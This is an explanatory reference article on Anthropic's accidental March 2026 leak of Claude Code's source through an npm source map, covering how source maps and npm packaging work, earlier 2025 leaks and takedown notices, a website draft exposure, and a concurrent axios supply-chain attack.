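# Anthropic's accidental leak of the Claude Code source code in March 2026

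## Claude Code, npm packages and source maps

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models. It lets a Claude model read and edit files and run commands on a user's computer, so a programmer can ask for a bug fix in ordinary English. Anthropic charges for access and keeps the source code closed, but at the end of March 2026 it accidentally released that code. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Inside Claude Code*, version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links a published program to the code its developers wrote. The file exposed about 512,000 lines of source code for the program around the model, but not the model itself or any customer data.

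Claude Code was just over a year old at the time of the leak. Anthropic released it as a "limited research preview" on 24 February 2025 and to the general public on 22 May 2025, according to the *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT. In the launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic said it wanted to learn how developers used Claude for coding so that it could improve later models. With the general release, announced in *Claude 4*, the company added extensions for VS Code and the JetBrains code editors.

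Anthropic reported that Claude Code reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue in November 2025, six months after its general release. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) explained in *Anthropic acquires Bun* that run-rate revenue is the current month's revenue projected over a year. On 12 February 2026, while announcing a funding round that valued the company at $380 billion, Anthropic put Claude Code's run rate at over $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for the whole company. The product was less than a year old and made up roughly 18 percent of the total. Business customers accounted for more than half of Claude Code's revenue. Anthropic also cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4 percent of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. The February figures come from the company's own funding announcement, and the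 run rates are projections, but the code that leaked seven weeks later clearly belonged to one of Anthropic's main sources of income.

### The model and the harness

Despite their similar names, Claude and Claude Code are separate pieces of software that run in different places, and only Claude Code's source code leaked.

Claude is a neural network. What makes it Claude is its weights, the enormous set of numbers that it acquired in training, and these stay on servers that belong to Anthropic or to a cloud company, such as Amazon, that offers Claude to its own customers. What a user installs is the agent harness: ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, context, permissions and memory. Anthropic's documentation has the short version: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The word "inside" is figurative. As Anthropic's *Data usage* explains, the program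 runs locally and sends the user's prompts over the network to reach the model. (Anthropic also offers a web version, which runs on its own virtual machines.)

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The harness combines this request with other context, such as the project's standing instructions, and sends it all to the model. The model can only produce text, but that text can include a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something, in this case to run the tests. The harness runs them on the user's machine and sends the error messages back. The model then requests a search, the contents of the relevant files, an edit, and finally another run of the tests to check whether the edit worked.

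The harness can block a tool call before it runs. *Components of A Coding Agent*, by the machine-learning author Raschka, lists the checks such software typically makes: whether the tool is known, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user has to approve, and whether the file is inside the project.

None of this code contains model weights, so someone with a perfect copy of the harness could send requests and carry out the replies, but would still need a model. The copy would still be useful. Raschka argues that the leading models have become so alike that the harness can decide which product works better, and even suspects that GLM-5, an open-weight model, could perform about as well in a similar harness as Claude Opus 4.6 does in Claude Code. Raschka admits that this is speculation, and notes that models usually do better with some extra training for their particular harness, which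 a copy of the code does not supply.

### Minified bundles and source maps

The harness has to be on the user's machine to work, so every user has always had a copy of it. The 2025 wording of Anthropic's *Data usage* says that Claude Code comes from npm, the public registry developers use to install JavaScript software. The copy on npm was a minified bundle, which runs normally but is hard for people to read.

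Developers usually write a large program as many separate files, with comments to explain the difficult parts. Many write in TypeScript, which is JavaScript plus labels for the kind of data that each variable holds. Before they publish, a tool called a bundler merges the files into one, and a minifier compresses the result. Take an invented file, `price.ts`, with two commented lines:

```
const taxRate: number = 0.2; // placeholder until finance confirms
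console.log(100 * taxRate); // remove before launch
```

A minifier might turn it into this single line, in a file called `price.js`:

```
const t=.2;console.log(100*t);
```

Both comments, the spacing and the type label `: number` are gone, and the name `taxRate` has been shortened to `t`. Bundling many files together also removes the folders, the file names and the boundaries between files. A human reader needs most of this information, though the computer needs none of it. The second comment cannot be worked out from the remaining code, and in a real product it might be the most interesting thing on the page.

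Minifying does not encrypt a program, and it leaves text in quotation marks unchanged because the program has to display or send exactly that text. This includes a harness's written instructions to its model. People began to take the bundle apart as soon as Claude Code came out. A programmer who publishes as yuyz0112 pointed out that the repository was closed but that a JavaScript program has "NO SECRETS", and used language models to reconstruct what the minified code did. Anthropic later added an installer that delivers Claude Code as a single executable file, built with the JavaScript toolkit Bun. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code's $1B ARR*, the program reached millions of users in that form. The executable was harder to open but contained the same kind of bundle. In *Reverse Engineering basics*, gdberrio located the JavaScript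 inside it and copied out nearly 10 megabytes of the code with a standard command.

Compression makes trouble for the developers too. When a minified program crashes, the error report points to some column of one immensely long line, and that is of little help to the person who has to fix it. Source maps exist to translate such a position back into a file, a line and a column of the original. The standards body Ecma International made the format an official standard in December 2024, and its *Source map format specification* (2024) names this translation of error reports as one of two goals, next to debugging in general. A map usually takes the name of the file it describes and adds `.map`. For the example above, a pared-down `price.js.map` would look like this:

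```
{
  "version": 3,
  "file": "price.js",
  "sources": ["price.ts"],
  "sourcesContent": ["const taxRate: number = 0.2; // placeholder until finance confirms\nconsole.log(100 * taxRate); // remove before launch\n"],
  "names": [],
  "mappings": "AAAA,WACA"
}
```

The field `sources` lists the original files, here only one. The field `mappings` does the translating. Its entries look like gibberish because the designers of the format wanted small files, and each letter stands for a number: A is 0, B is 1, C is 2, and so on through the alphabet. Ecma International's *Source map format specification* (2026) gives the order of the numbers in an entry:

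1. the column in the minified line
2. the position of the original file in the `sources` list
3. the line in that file
4. the column in that line

All four count from zero, so `AAAA` is four zeros. It maps the start of the minified line to the first column of the first line in the first file listed. In both versions, `const` is at that position.

The second entry, `WACA`, is a little harder to decode because its numbers are steps from the previous entry and the lowest binary digit of each holds its sign. W is 22, or 10110 in binary. The final 0 means plus, and the remaining 1011 is 11, so the entry describes a point eleven columns further along the minified line, where `console` begins. A is 0, so the source file is the same. C is 2, which becomes 1 without its sign digit, so the source position moves down one line. The last A leaves the source column unchanged. So `console` in the minified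 line comes from the start of line two of `price.ts`. Steps larger than 15 take more than one letter (Ecma International's example is `iB`, for 17). An entry can also have a fifth number, omitted here, that points into the `names` list, from which a debugger could restore `taxRate`.

Reading the source requires none of this arithmetic, because the `sourcesContent` field holds the original text of `price.ts` word for word, including both comments. The `\n` marks are line breaks. For a bundle of a thousand files, the field would hold a thousand texts in the same order as the paths in `sources`, and a short script could rebuild the project, including its folders, by writing each text to its path. The field is optional, according to the documentation of a source map library in the Chromium code repository. It is empty in Ecma International's sample map, and such a map contains file names and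 positions but not the source text.

Developers can use a feature flag, a switch in the code, to keep an unfinished feature off for some or all users. If the flag is off for everyone when they build the bundle, the bundler can remove the feature's code. A source map can still include that code, because each text in `sourcesContent` is a whole original file.

### How npm assembles a package

A source map helps developers but is not needed to run the program, so a company with closed source code will normally want to keep it in-house. Whether the map is published depends on a few lines of configuration.

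An npm package is a folder containing a program and a file called `package.json` that describes it. When the developer runs `npm publish`, npm packs the folder into one compressed archive and uploads it to the registry, and every user who installs that version gets the same archive. In its *Developers* guide, npm warns that "pretty much everything in that folder will be exposed by default". Built-in exceptions include version control records and `.npmrc`, a settings file that can hold passwords. npm does not list files ending in `.map` among the exceptions.

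Developers can limit which files npm publishes in two ways. They can list files to exclude in `.npmignore`, or list files to include under `files` in `package.json`. For example, if a folder contains `price.ts`, `price.js`, `price.js.map` and `package.json`, npm publishes all four by default. Adding `*.map` to `.npmignore` would exclude `price.js.map`. Setting `"files": ["price.js"]` in `package.json` would make npm publish only `price.js` and `package.json`.

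An ignore file lets through any file its author did not think to exclude, so if a build tool starts to produce a new kind of file, that file can end up in the package without anyone deciding to publish it. An include list leaves out any file its author forgot to list. Adam Baldwin, who reviewed the npm registry for security problems, called the include list "by far the safest way" in a guest post on npm's blog. When he wrote the post, *Publishing what you mean to publish*, only 57,000 of about half a million public packages used one. An include list can still let a source map through, because an entry can be a whole folder, as in the sample list in npm's *Files & Ignores*, and the build tool may write its source map into that folder.

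Many projects already have a `.gitignore` file, which keeps material out of the developers' code repository, and npm follows it if there is no `.npmignore`. Once an `.npmignore` exists, npm stops reading `.gitignore`, a change that is easy to miss. Baldwin describes a developer who excludes a file of secret settings in `.gitignore`, later adds an `.npmignore` without repeating the entry, and publishes the secrets. Developers can guard against all of these errors by running `npm pack`, which builds the same archive on their own machine, and checking its contents before the upload.

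A publisher can withdraw a version after uploading it, but Baldwin advises treating anything sensitive in it as compromised, because other servers copy each new package as soon as it appears. A publisher can change a leaked password but has no similar remedy for leaked source code, which other users can copy on GitHub with one click. GitHub calls such a copy a fork. It is a new repository, under another user's account, that starts with everything in the original. A fork network is a repository together with all the forks that descend from it, including forks of forks.

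## Anthropic's earlier leaks, February 2025 to 26 March 2026

Claude Code's source had leaked before version 2.1.88. The Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) recalled in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that an early version exposed the original code in a similar way in February 2025, the month the product came out. Anthropic then had to get the copies off GitHub. A year later, five days before the second source leak became public, Fortune reported that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files from its website accessible to anyone who knew how to request them.

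### The source maps of February 2025

One widely copied version of the 2025 code was in the GitHub repository `dnakov/claude-code`. In a thread about it on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a participant who had apparently posted the code said that Anthropic had published Claude Code with full source maps and later removed them. The participant had extracted the code "for learning purposes". Anyone who had installed the release already had the map on their own disk, so extracting the code didn't require breaking into anything.

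Readers of the code could see how the tool worked and how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Nolan. A commenter in the Hacker News thread complained that even the system prompt, the standing instructions the harness sends to the model, had leaked. The loss was smaller than it sounded, because people could also read the prompt in the minified bundle Anthropic had meant to publish.

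The same commenter blamed "amateurs and rookies at Anthropic". Another thought this unfair, since anyone can take such a program apart anyway and Anthropic had built something decent. A third had used Aider, another coding tool, to send the leaked code to Claude, and said it was fun to chat with Claude about it.

According to Nolan, Anthropic removed the software and took down the public code. CodePawl (2026), in *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map*, adds that the company rushed to withdraw the package and clear npm's cached copies, but that someone recovered the source from the undo history of the text editor Sublime Text. Presumably this person had opened the file before a clean version replaced it, so the editor still had the earlier text.

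The website Noqta identifies the affected releases as 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, and reports that cached copies remained available through npm after Anthropic had pulled both. This is hard to reconcile with a successful purge of the cache. Neither CodePawl nor Noqta is a strong source for events a year earlier, but both report that copies survived the removal, and the hundreds of repositories on GitHub confirm this.

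Some of the readable code in circulation was reconstructed from the minified code in the official npm package, not taken from a source map. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley posted one such reconstruction on 1 March 2025 and called it a "cleanroom deobfuscation", although programmers normally use "cleanroom" for a rewrite by people who have not seen the original code. Ecosyste.ms' *claude-code-source-code-deobfuscation* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of software repositories, shows that Huntley stopped changing it the same day and that other users had forked it 228 times by June. A reconstruction contains guesses at the lost names and explanations, which a source map can preserve as Anthropic wrote them.

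### The takedown notices of March 2025

Anthropic sent GitHub takedown notices for copies on the site. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, lets copyright owners ask a website to remove material they believe infringes their copyright. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, including two from Anthropic dated 10 March 2025. Anthropic had revised both after GitHub asked for changes.

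The larger notice asked GitHub to remove the whole `dnakov/claude-code` repository. Anthropic named its own public repository, `anthropics/claude-code`, as the original work and said it was not under an open-source licence. In both notices, Anthropic's representative made the standard statements in GitHub's form, swearing to the notice's accuracy under penalty of perjury and affirming that they had considered fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

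GitHub warns complainants on its form that they have to identify each fork separately. Anthropic listed fewer than 200 forks, including a few with new names such as `gemini-code` and `sonnet-k0d3`. It also wrote that it had reviewed a representative number and believed "all or most of the forks" infringed to the same extent as the parent. In a note at the top of the notice, GitHub (2025) explained that because the network had more than 100 repositories and Anthropic had alleged that most of them infringed, it processed the notice against the entire network of 438. The notice therefore covered more than 200 repositories that Anthropic hadn't listed and that possibly no one at the company had looked at.

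The other notice concerned OpenAGI, a modified version of Claude Code. In the repository's readme, or introductory text, the developer wrote that OpenAGI used TypeScript code extracted from the official Claude Code package, with the login requirement removed. Users needed only an Anthropic API key, a password-like code that lets a program use the company's models and charges the key's owner. They would still have paid for Claude, but used it through a program that Anthropic did not control. Anthropic quoted the readme as evidence that every file in the repository was a copy.

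The notice listed 11 forks of OpenAGI. The network was far too small for the rule about 100 repositories, but GitHub still processed the notice against all 15 repositories in it. GitHub (2025) said it did so because users were still forking the network when the notice arrived and Anthropic had identified every fork known at the time.

In both notices, Anthropic answered "No" when asked whether it had technological measures in place to control access to the work. It accused the repositories' owners of copying and did not use the DMCA's separate provisions against breaking such measures. Copying was the more natural complaint because Anthropic had itself sent the code to every user.

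Anthropic mentioned no source map in either notice. In the OpenAGI notice, it wrote that its GitHub repository had "contained additional files beyond what is now shown" when first created. This suggests that the copied files had been in the repository, but according to both the OpenAGI readme and the Hacker News participant, the code came from the published package. The same files may have been in both places, though the available evidence better supports the package as the origin. The origin makes little difference to the copyright claim, because Anthropic was claiming code it had written in either case.

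Later reporting did not clearly distinguish extracting the code from reconstructing it. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic sent a takedown notice because outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code. That describes Huntley's project well, but neither of the two notices names Huntley's repository. OpenAGI's developer, by contrast, wrote openly about extracting the TypeScript.

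### The website files and the Mythos draft

The exposure of March 2026, which was unrelated to Claude Code, came from Anthropic's content management system (CMS), the software used to store and edit its website content. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that unpublished material in the CMS was open to the public. Fortune had asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to review the material. Pauwels found close to 3,000 files linked to Anthropic's blog that the company had never published on its news or research pages.

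Anthropic kept everything for its website, finished or not, in one central store that did not require a login. Someone with technical knowledge could list the files and download them, including drafts, though an ordinary visitor to the site would not have come across the drafts. Some of the files also had public web addresses.

The underlying fault was that the system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Cybersecurity professionals who examined the data for Fortune concluded that Anthropic had apparently forgotten to restrict some of the documents. This default is harmless for a logo on a published page, but a draft announcement in the same store stays private only if someone remembers to change the setting, and the draft looks unpublished on the website either way.

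Most of the files seem to have been unimportant. Nolan describes many as discarded or unused images, banners and logos from past blog posts. One image, apparently for internal use, had a title that mentioned an employee's "parental leave". The files also included details of an invitation-only retreat in the United Kingdom for the chief executives of large European companies, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, planned to attend. Anthropic described the retreat as part of a series of events it had hosted over the previous year.

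A draft blog post about an unreleased model got most of the attention. Anthropic used two names for the model, Mythos and Capybara. At the time, the company sold its models in three sizes, with Haiku the smallest, Sonnet in the middle and Opus the largest and most capable. According to Nolan, the draft described Capybara as a new tier above Opus, larger and more capable but more expensive, and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Elsewhere in the files, Anthropic called the model the most capable it had trained.

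When Fortune asked, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers and called it a "step change", with particular advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. It announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, twelve days after the report. It gave access only to selected organisations because the model could find vulnerabilities in software, so the warning in the draft reflected a real concern.

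Anthropic closed off the files after Fortune told it about them on 26 March. A spokesperson attributed the exposure to "human error in the CMS configuration" and said an issue with an external CMS tool had made draft content accessible. Anthropic denied that Claude had caused the exposure, an obvious possibility because the company had boasted of automating much of its software development with Claude and other technology firms had recently had trouble with AI-generated code. It also played down the contents as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

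That description fits most of what Nolan reported. But an announcement of the company's next model matters commercially, even if leaking it doesn't harm its infrastructure.

Apple has made comparable mistakes. Nolan mentions that it listed the names of new iPhones in a public file hours before their launch in 2018. In late 2025 Apple also released a redesigned App Store website with debugging files still active, which let anyone with a browser read the site's code. The App Store case is closer to the Claude Code leaks than to the CMS exposure. Nolan also points out that coding agents, including Claude Code, have made accidentally exposed material easier to find, because they can quickly write scripts that search a whole store of public files for patterns a person might miss.

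### Packaging, storage and the count of leaks

The February 2025 leak was a packaging fault in which Anthropic included source maps in a release. The CMS exposure came from a storage setting rather than a release. Anyone who requested the files could get them from the system where they were already stored.

Anthropic could stop further downloads from the CMS by changing who had access, and only people who had already found the files could have copies. Fortune, for example, had the draft post. Withdrawing the package, however, did not remove the copies that users had already installed.

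No single check would have caught both faults. Listing the contents of the npm archive before upload would have revealed the source map. To find the open drafts, someone would have had to query the CMS from outside, without logging in, and compare the results with the website. But both systems made most files public by default unless someone excluded them.

Reports disagree on how many leaks Anthropic had had by 31 March 2026, mostly because they count different things. Axios called the leak of version 2.1.88 the second "in just over a year", which is consistent with counting from February 2025. Noqta also calls it the second, but counts the two faulty releases of 2025 as one leak. The security company Trend Micro also counts two, but its other incident is the exposure of the Mythos draft. It calls that a source exposure, although the reported files were website material, not program code.

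CodePawl counts at least three leaks of Claude Code's source, dated February 2025, "~Sep 2025" and 31 March 2026, but gives no evidence for the September leak. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) also calls the March 2026 leak "reportedly the third instance" of this kind of error. It refers to earlier versions from 2025 without saying which, and counts the Mythos exposure separately. Counting Noqta's two releases as separate leaks would also give a total of three, without a September leak.

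The evidence best supports counting two leaks of Claude Code's source, in February 2025 and March 2026, and treating the CMS exposure between them as a separate incident.

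## 31 March 2026: how version 2.1.88 exposed the source code

### The timeline

Reports disagree about whether Anthropic published version 2.1.88 on 30 or 31 March. The security company SOCRadar's *Claude Code Leak* (2026) takes the earlier date from Anthropic's changelog, and *Inside Claude Code* also gives 30 March. VentureBeat (2026) and Ars Technica's *Entire Claude Code CLI source code leaks thanks to exposed map file* place the release in the early morning of 31 March. None of the four gives an hour. Time zones could explain the difference, because Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where 10 pm is 1 am the next day in New York. The journalists may instead have assumed that the package was released the day the news broke.

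The first firm time is 4:23 am Eastern (08:23 UTC) on 31 March, when Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, posted on X that Claude Code's source had leaked "via a map file in their npm registry". VentureBeat reported the time, and the number in the post's address confirms it, because X bases these numbers on the time of posting. Dividing one by 4,194,304 (2²²) and dropping the remainder gives the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. *What Actually Leaked From Claude Code This Time?* (2026) lists Shou's post as number 2038894956459290963, which gives a time of 08:23:33 UTC.

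The post linked to an archive of the code, so readers could get it without installing the package or knowing what a source map was. The post drew more than 30 million views, according to *Anthropic accidentally posts source code of Claude AI agent* (Ghaffary and Anderson, Bloomberg). Copies appeared on GitHub within hours, though nobody seems to have recorded when the first one went up. alex000kim (2026), a programmer who uses Claude Code daily, made one of the copies and spent the morning reading it. Ars Technica reported that users had forked one public repository tens of thousands of times.

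Anthropic withdrew the package the same day. The hour is not public, but alex000kim's blog post of 31 March already mentions the withdrawal.

Anthropic confirmed the leak by early afternoon on the US East Coast, or soon after. Nolan's report for Fortune, which includes a statement from an Anthropic spokesperson, is time-stamped 2:15 pm Eastern, almost ten hours after Shou's post, but Fortune later updated the article, so the stamp is only a rough guide. Anthropic gave much the same statement to several other outlets, calling the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and promising measures to prevent another. The version sent to VentureBeat began with "Earlier today", which fits a release on 31 March a little better than one on the 30th, unless the spokesperson meant the discovery of the leak.

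### The source map and the zip archive

Screenshots that SOCRadar collected of the npm package show a file called `cli.js.map` next to the program itself, `cli.js`. From the 59.8-megabyte map, people recovered about 1,900 TypeScript files with about 512,000 lines of code. Some outlets rounded these figures to 2,000 files and 500,000 lines.

Reports differ on how people got the source from the map. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* (2026) states that the map's `sourcesContent` field contained all of the source. alex000kim also describes a map containing the full, readable source. Penligent, a security company, notes that people who put copies on GitHub said they had rebuilt the source by unpacking `cli.js.map`. The file's size fits their account, since 59.8 megabytes spread over 512,000 lines is about 117 bytes per line, which leaves ample room for both the code and the position data.

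Axios instead reported that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, which held the source. InfoQ repeated this and identified the storage as Cloudflare's R2 service. Two blog posts, NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* (2026) and akitaonrails's *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), say that the map both contained the code and referred to a zip file. Both credit the detail about the zip file to the news site The Register.

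Shou's post linked to an archive, so one certainly existed, but it is much less clear whether it belonged to Anthropic. Anyone can rent R2 storage, and neither Axios nor InfoQ explains how it knew who owned this storage. A link to a zip file would also be odd in a source map. An entry in the `sources` field can be a web address, but a debugger couldn't use an archive.

The archive's reported contents also suggest that someone extracted it from the map. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* describes a storage bucket with 1,900 TypeScript files and more than 500,000 lines, the same figures that others give for the map. A company's backup of a whole project would normally also include tests, build scripts and documentation. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Shou found the map, decoded it and published the files.

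Most likely, Shou or someone Shou knew unpacked the map and uploaded the result, and reporters then mistook the upload for Anthropic's. This is an inference, and Penligent treats the exact route as unresolved. Both versions could still be true. The map alone was enough to expose the source code, but if Anthropic also left an open archive on its own storage, that was a second mistake, which withdrawing the npm package would not have fixed.

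### Rival explanations of the cause

The source map reached the public only because Anthropic's build created it and npm included it in the package. Most explanations from the first days cover just one of these steps.

The most common explanation was a missing exclusion rule. Trend Micro states as fact that Anthropic's `.npmignore` file failed to exclude files ending in `.map`. huizhou92 (2026), in *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source*, blames an engineer for forgetting that rule. Neither says how they knew. A source map covers only the files that went into the program, and `.npmignore` is not one of them, so reading the leaked code would not have revealed Anthropic's packaging rules. Anthropic may not even have relied on `.npmignore`, because an include list in `package.json` can also keep files out of a package.

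The explanation is still true in a weak sense, since a working rule against `.map` files would have stopped the leak, but it doesn't show why the leak happened with this release. Anthropic releases new versions of Claude Code frequently, and 2.1.88 is the only 2026 version that these reports name as faulty. If the rule had always been missing, something else about this release must have been different.

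Trend Micro, InfoQ and akitaonrails attribute the leak to Bun, which Anthropic uses to build Claude Code. They all say that Bun creates source maps unless a developer turns them off. But Bun's documentation lists `"none"` as the default for the `sourcemap` setting, which means the bundler creates no map. This documentation dates from November 2026, so it doesn't strictly prove what the default was in March.

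A developer can ask Bun for a source map by adding `--sourcemap` to the build command. A list of command options from Bun, in circulation in April 2026, gives `linked` as the default when the flag has no value, and `linked` means a separate `.map` file next to the program. Someone who read only that line could easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that Bun makes maps by default. If maps were off by default, somebody at Anthropic chose to make one. Making a map for debugging is normal, as long as it stays inside the company.

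NodeSource, a company that sells tools for JavaScript servers, blamed the leak on a bug in Bun (issue 28001) that caused source maps to appear even in production mode. The bug was real, and *fix(html): disable source maps in production mode for HTML bundles* (robobun, 2026) proposed a repair on 11 March 2026. Claude wrote the repair, and robobun is an automated account on Bun's repository. The leak happened twenty days later and also involved Bun and a source map, which made the bug look like a likely cause.

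But the bug affected the part of Bun that serves web pages to a browser. The fix changes a file called `HTMLBundle.zig`, and its tests start a web server and check whether a visitor can fetch the map. Claude Code runs in a terminal and has no web pages of this kind. When people began to blame Bun, its creator, Jarred Sumner, said the same, writing, "This has nothing to do with claude code." Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, also wrote that the leak was "not related to bun" and said a developer's error had caused it. Both had a reason to defend Bun, which Anthropic had bought a few months before, but the main evidence is the fix itself, which anyone can read.

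Cherny gave the fullest explanation from inside the company in another post on X, which ITPro quotes. Cherny wrote that the deployment included a manual step that Anthropic should have automated better, and that the team had already improved the automation and had more changes on the way. Cherny declined to blame anyone: "it's never an individual's fault - it's the process, the culture, or the infra". According to The Times of India's *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of $2.5 billion coding tool, makes a ‘clarification’*, Anthropic did not fire anyone over the leak.

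Cherny ran the team and could ask the people involved, so this account deserves more weight than the outside theories. But it is very short, and Cherny didn't say what the manual step was. One possibility is that the build routinely produced a map for internal use, and a person had to remove it or choose a different setting before publishing. Forgetting to do so once would explain why a single version was affected, and the exclusion rule would have been the safeguard to catch the slip. Nobody at Anthropic has confirmed this sequence, but it fits what Cherny wrote.

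Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Fortune that the mistake looked like human error after someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them. Paz was judging from outside and offered no evidence of a shortcut, so there is little reason to prefer his version. But Anthropic's denial is not very reassuring, because if the release went through the normal safeguards, they failed to keep a 59.8-megabyte debugging file out of a public package. Paz also told Fortune that large companies usually require several checks and that Anthropic seemed not to have such a process, which is closer to Cherny's account.

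Some people on X wondered whether an employee had leaked the code on purpose, because this was Anthropic's second exposure in a week. alex000kim thought this unlikely, and no evidence for it has come out. Forgetting a step is a much simpler explanation, especially since Anthropic had already published source maps by mistake in 2025.

### The axios compromise

Some users had a more urgent problem that night because an attacker had put malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, on npm. The library is unrelated to the news outlet Axios, which covered the Claude Code leak. *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (Willison, 2026) puts the library's use at 101 million downloads a week. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports that 174,000 other npm packages depend on it.

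The security company Tenable (2026) explains that the attacker took over the npm account of axios's lead maintainer and published versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 of the library. The attacker left the axios code unchanged but added a dependency, a further package that npm fetches automatically. It was called `plain-crypto-js`, a name close to that of the genuine package `crypto-js`. npm lets a package run a script right after installation, and the script in `plain-crypto-js` downloaded a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the computer. Tenable attributes the attack to UNC1069, a group with links to North Korea.

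These are the main events in order, with the times of the attack from SOCRadar and Datadog Security Labs:

| UTC | US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March, 23:59 | 30 March, 7:59 pm | The attacker publishes the malicious `plain-crypto-js` |
| 31 March, 00:21 | 30 March, 8:21 pm | The first malicious version of axios appears |
| 31 March, 01:00 | 30 March, 9:00 pm | The second appears |
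| 31 March, about 03:25 | 30 March, about 11:25 pm | npm removes the malicious versions |
| 31 March, 08:23 | 31 March, 4:23 am | Shou posts about the Claude Code source map |

Other sources put the end of the attack at 03:15 or 03:29, which makes no practical difference. Any computer that installed one of the two bad versions during these three hours was at risk, whether it installed axios directly or because another package required it. This included automated build servers, which install packages unattended many times a day. SOCRadar's separate guide to the attack (2026) advised treating any machine that installed a bad version as fully compromised. Developers could check for the bad versions in their lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in a project. Projects that stayed on an older version of axios were safe.

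People understandably connected the two incidents, since both involved npm and happened on 31 March, at least in UTC. Claude Code also uses axios, as readers of the leaked source soon noticed. VentureBeat called the attack separate but warned in the same article that anyone who had installed or updated Claude Code through npm during the three hours might have received the trojan. InfoQ gave a similar warning, citing Claude Code's dependence on axios.

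For people who installed only Claude Code, the danger was probably smaller than this suggests. Claude Code is distributed as a bundle, which normally contains copies of the libraries the program needs. npm would fetch a fresh copy of axios only if Claude Code's `package.json` also listed it as a dependency, and neither VentureBeat nor InfoQ shows that it did. Even if Anthropic had bundled a bad version of axios, that copy would have been harmless, because the trojan came from the install script of a different package. The warning was still a sensible precaution, since many Claude Code users are programmers whose other projects install axios directly.

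There is no sign that the attack caused the leak. Cherny's missed step explains the leak without any attacker, and a trojan built to take over computers has no obvious reason to add a source map to someone else's package. SOCRadar argues that the attack could hardly have caused the leak because Anthropic released version 2.1.88 on 30 March and the malicious axios versions came out on the 31st. This is weaker evidence, since the first malicious version appeared at 5:21 pm on 30 March in San Francisco, and a release later that evening would have the earlier date but still come after the attack. People who rushed to download version 2.1.88 after reading Shou's post could not have caught the trojan, because the malicious axios versions had been unavailable for about five hours.

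### What the leak contained

The leaked files showed how the harness handles tool calls, asks for permission and manages the model's context, and what written instructions it sends to Claude. Paz pointed out that they also revealed non-public details of how Claude Code connects to Anthropic's systems. Developers' comments in the code included internal names for models and some figures on how well they performed.

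Every installed copy already contained the prompts and the minified code, and one commenter quoted by InfoQ played down the leak for that reason, saying "Anyone who really wanted that already had it". But the source map restored what minifying had removed and included code that had never reached users in any form. alex000kim found working functions in the source that the build reduces to almost nothing in the public version.

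The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model, the claude.ai website, or the software on Anthropic's servers that receives and answers requests, which is not part of the package. Anthropic said that "No sensitive customer data or credentials were involved or exposed". The nature of the file supports the claim about customer data, because a source map is made from the program's code before any customer runs it and has no place for their conversations or projects. Developers sometimes leave passwords in source code, and the evidence that none were exposed here is mostly Anthropic's word, though thousands of people went through the files in the first day. SOCRadar saw no public evidence that anyone had stolen user data or broken into Anthropic's servers.

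Anthropic's phrase "not a security breach" is fair if a breach means that somebody broke in. akitaonrails called it technically true but complained that the result was the same. That's right about the secrecy of the code but not about customers, because an intruder on Anthropic's servers might have reached their data, which reading `cli.js.map` didn't allow. The leak affected customers less directly. Claude Code had access to their files, and anyone looking for weaknesses in it could now read how its permission checks worked.

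## What the code showed about how Claude Code works

On 14 April 2026, two weeks after the leak, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) described the whole harness in *Dive into Claude Code*. They worked from the 1,884 TypeScript files of version 2.1.88 and tied most of their claims to a named file or function. They found that the core of the harness is a simple loop that calls the model, runs the tools specified in its output, and repeats. Most of the code handles tasks around that loop, such as managing permissions, adding extra tools and keeping the conversation within the model's context window.

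### One request from start to finish

Liu and colleagues follow one example through the code: "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts." A file with that name would normally hold automatic checks of a program's login code. The user can type the request in a terminal or a code editor, or send it from another program. All of these lead to the same loop, in the file `query.ts`, which in outline does this:

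```
repeat:
    put together the context, and shorten it if necessary
    send it to the model
    if the reply contains no tool calls: stop
    for each tool call in the reply:
        check permission
        run the tool, or note why it was refused
    add the results to the conversation
```

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to send the full context every time. The context starts with the system prompt, to which the harness adds the project's state in Git (the program that tracks changes to code), the user's standing instructions from files called `CLAUDE.md`, descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far. The harness looks up the Git state and standing instructions once and reuses them, so it may miss changes made during the session.

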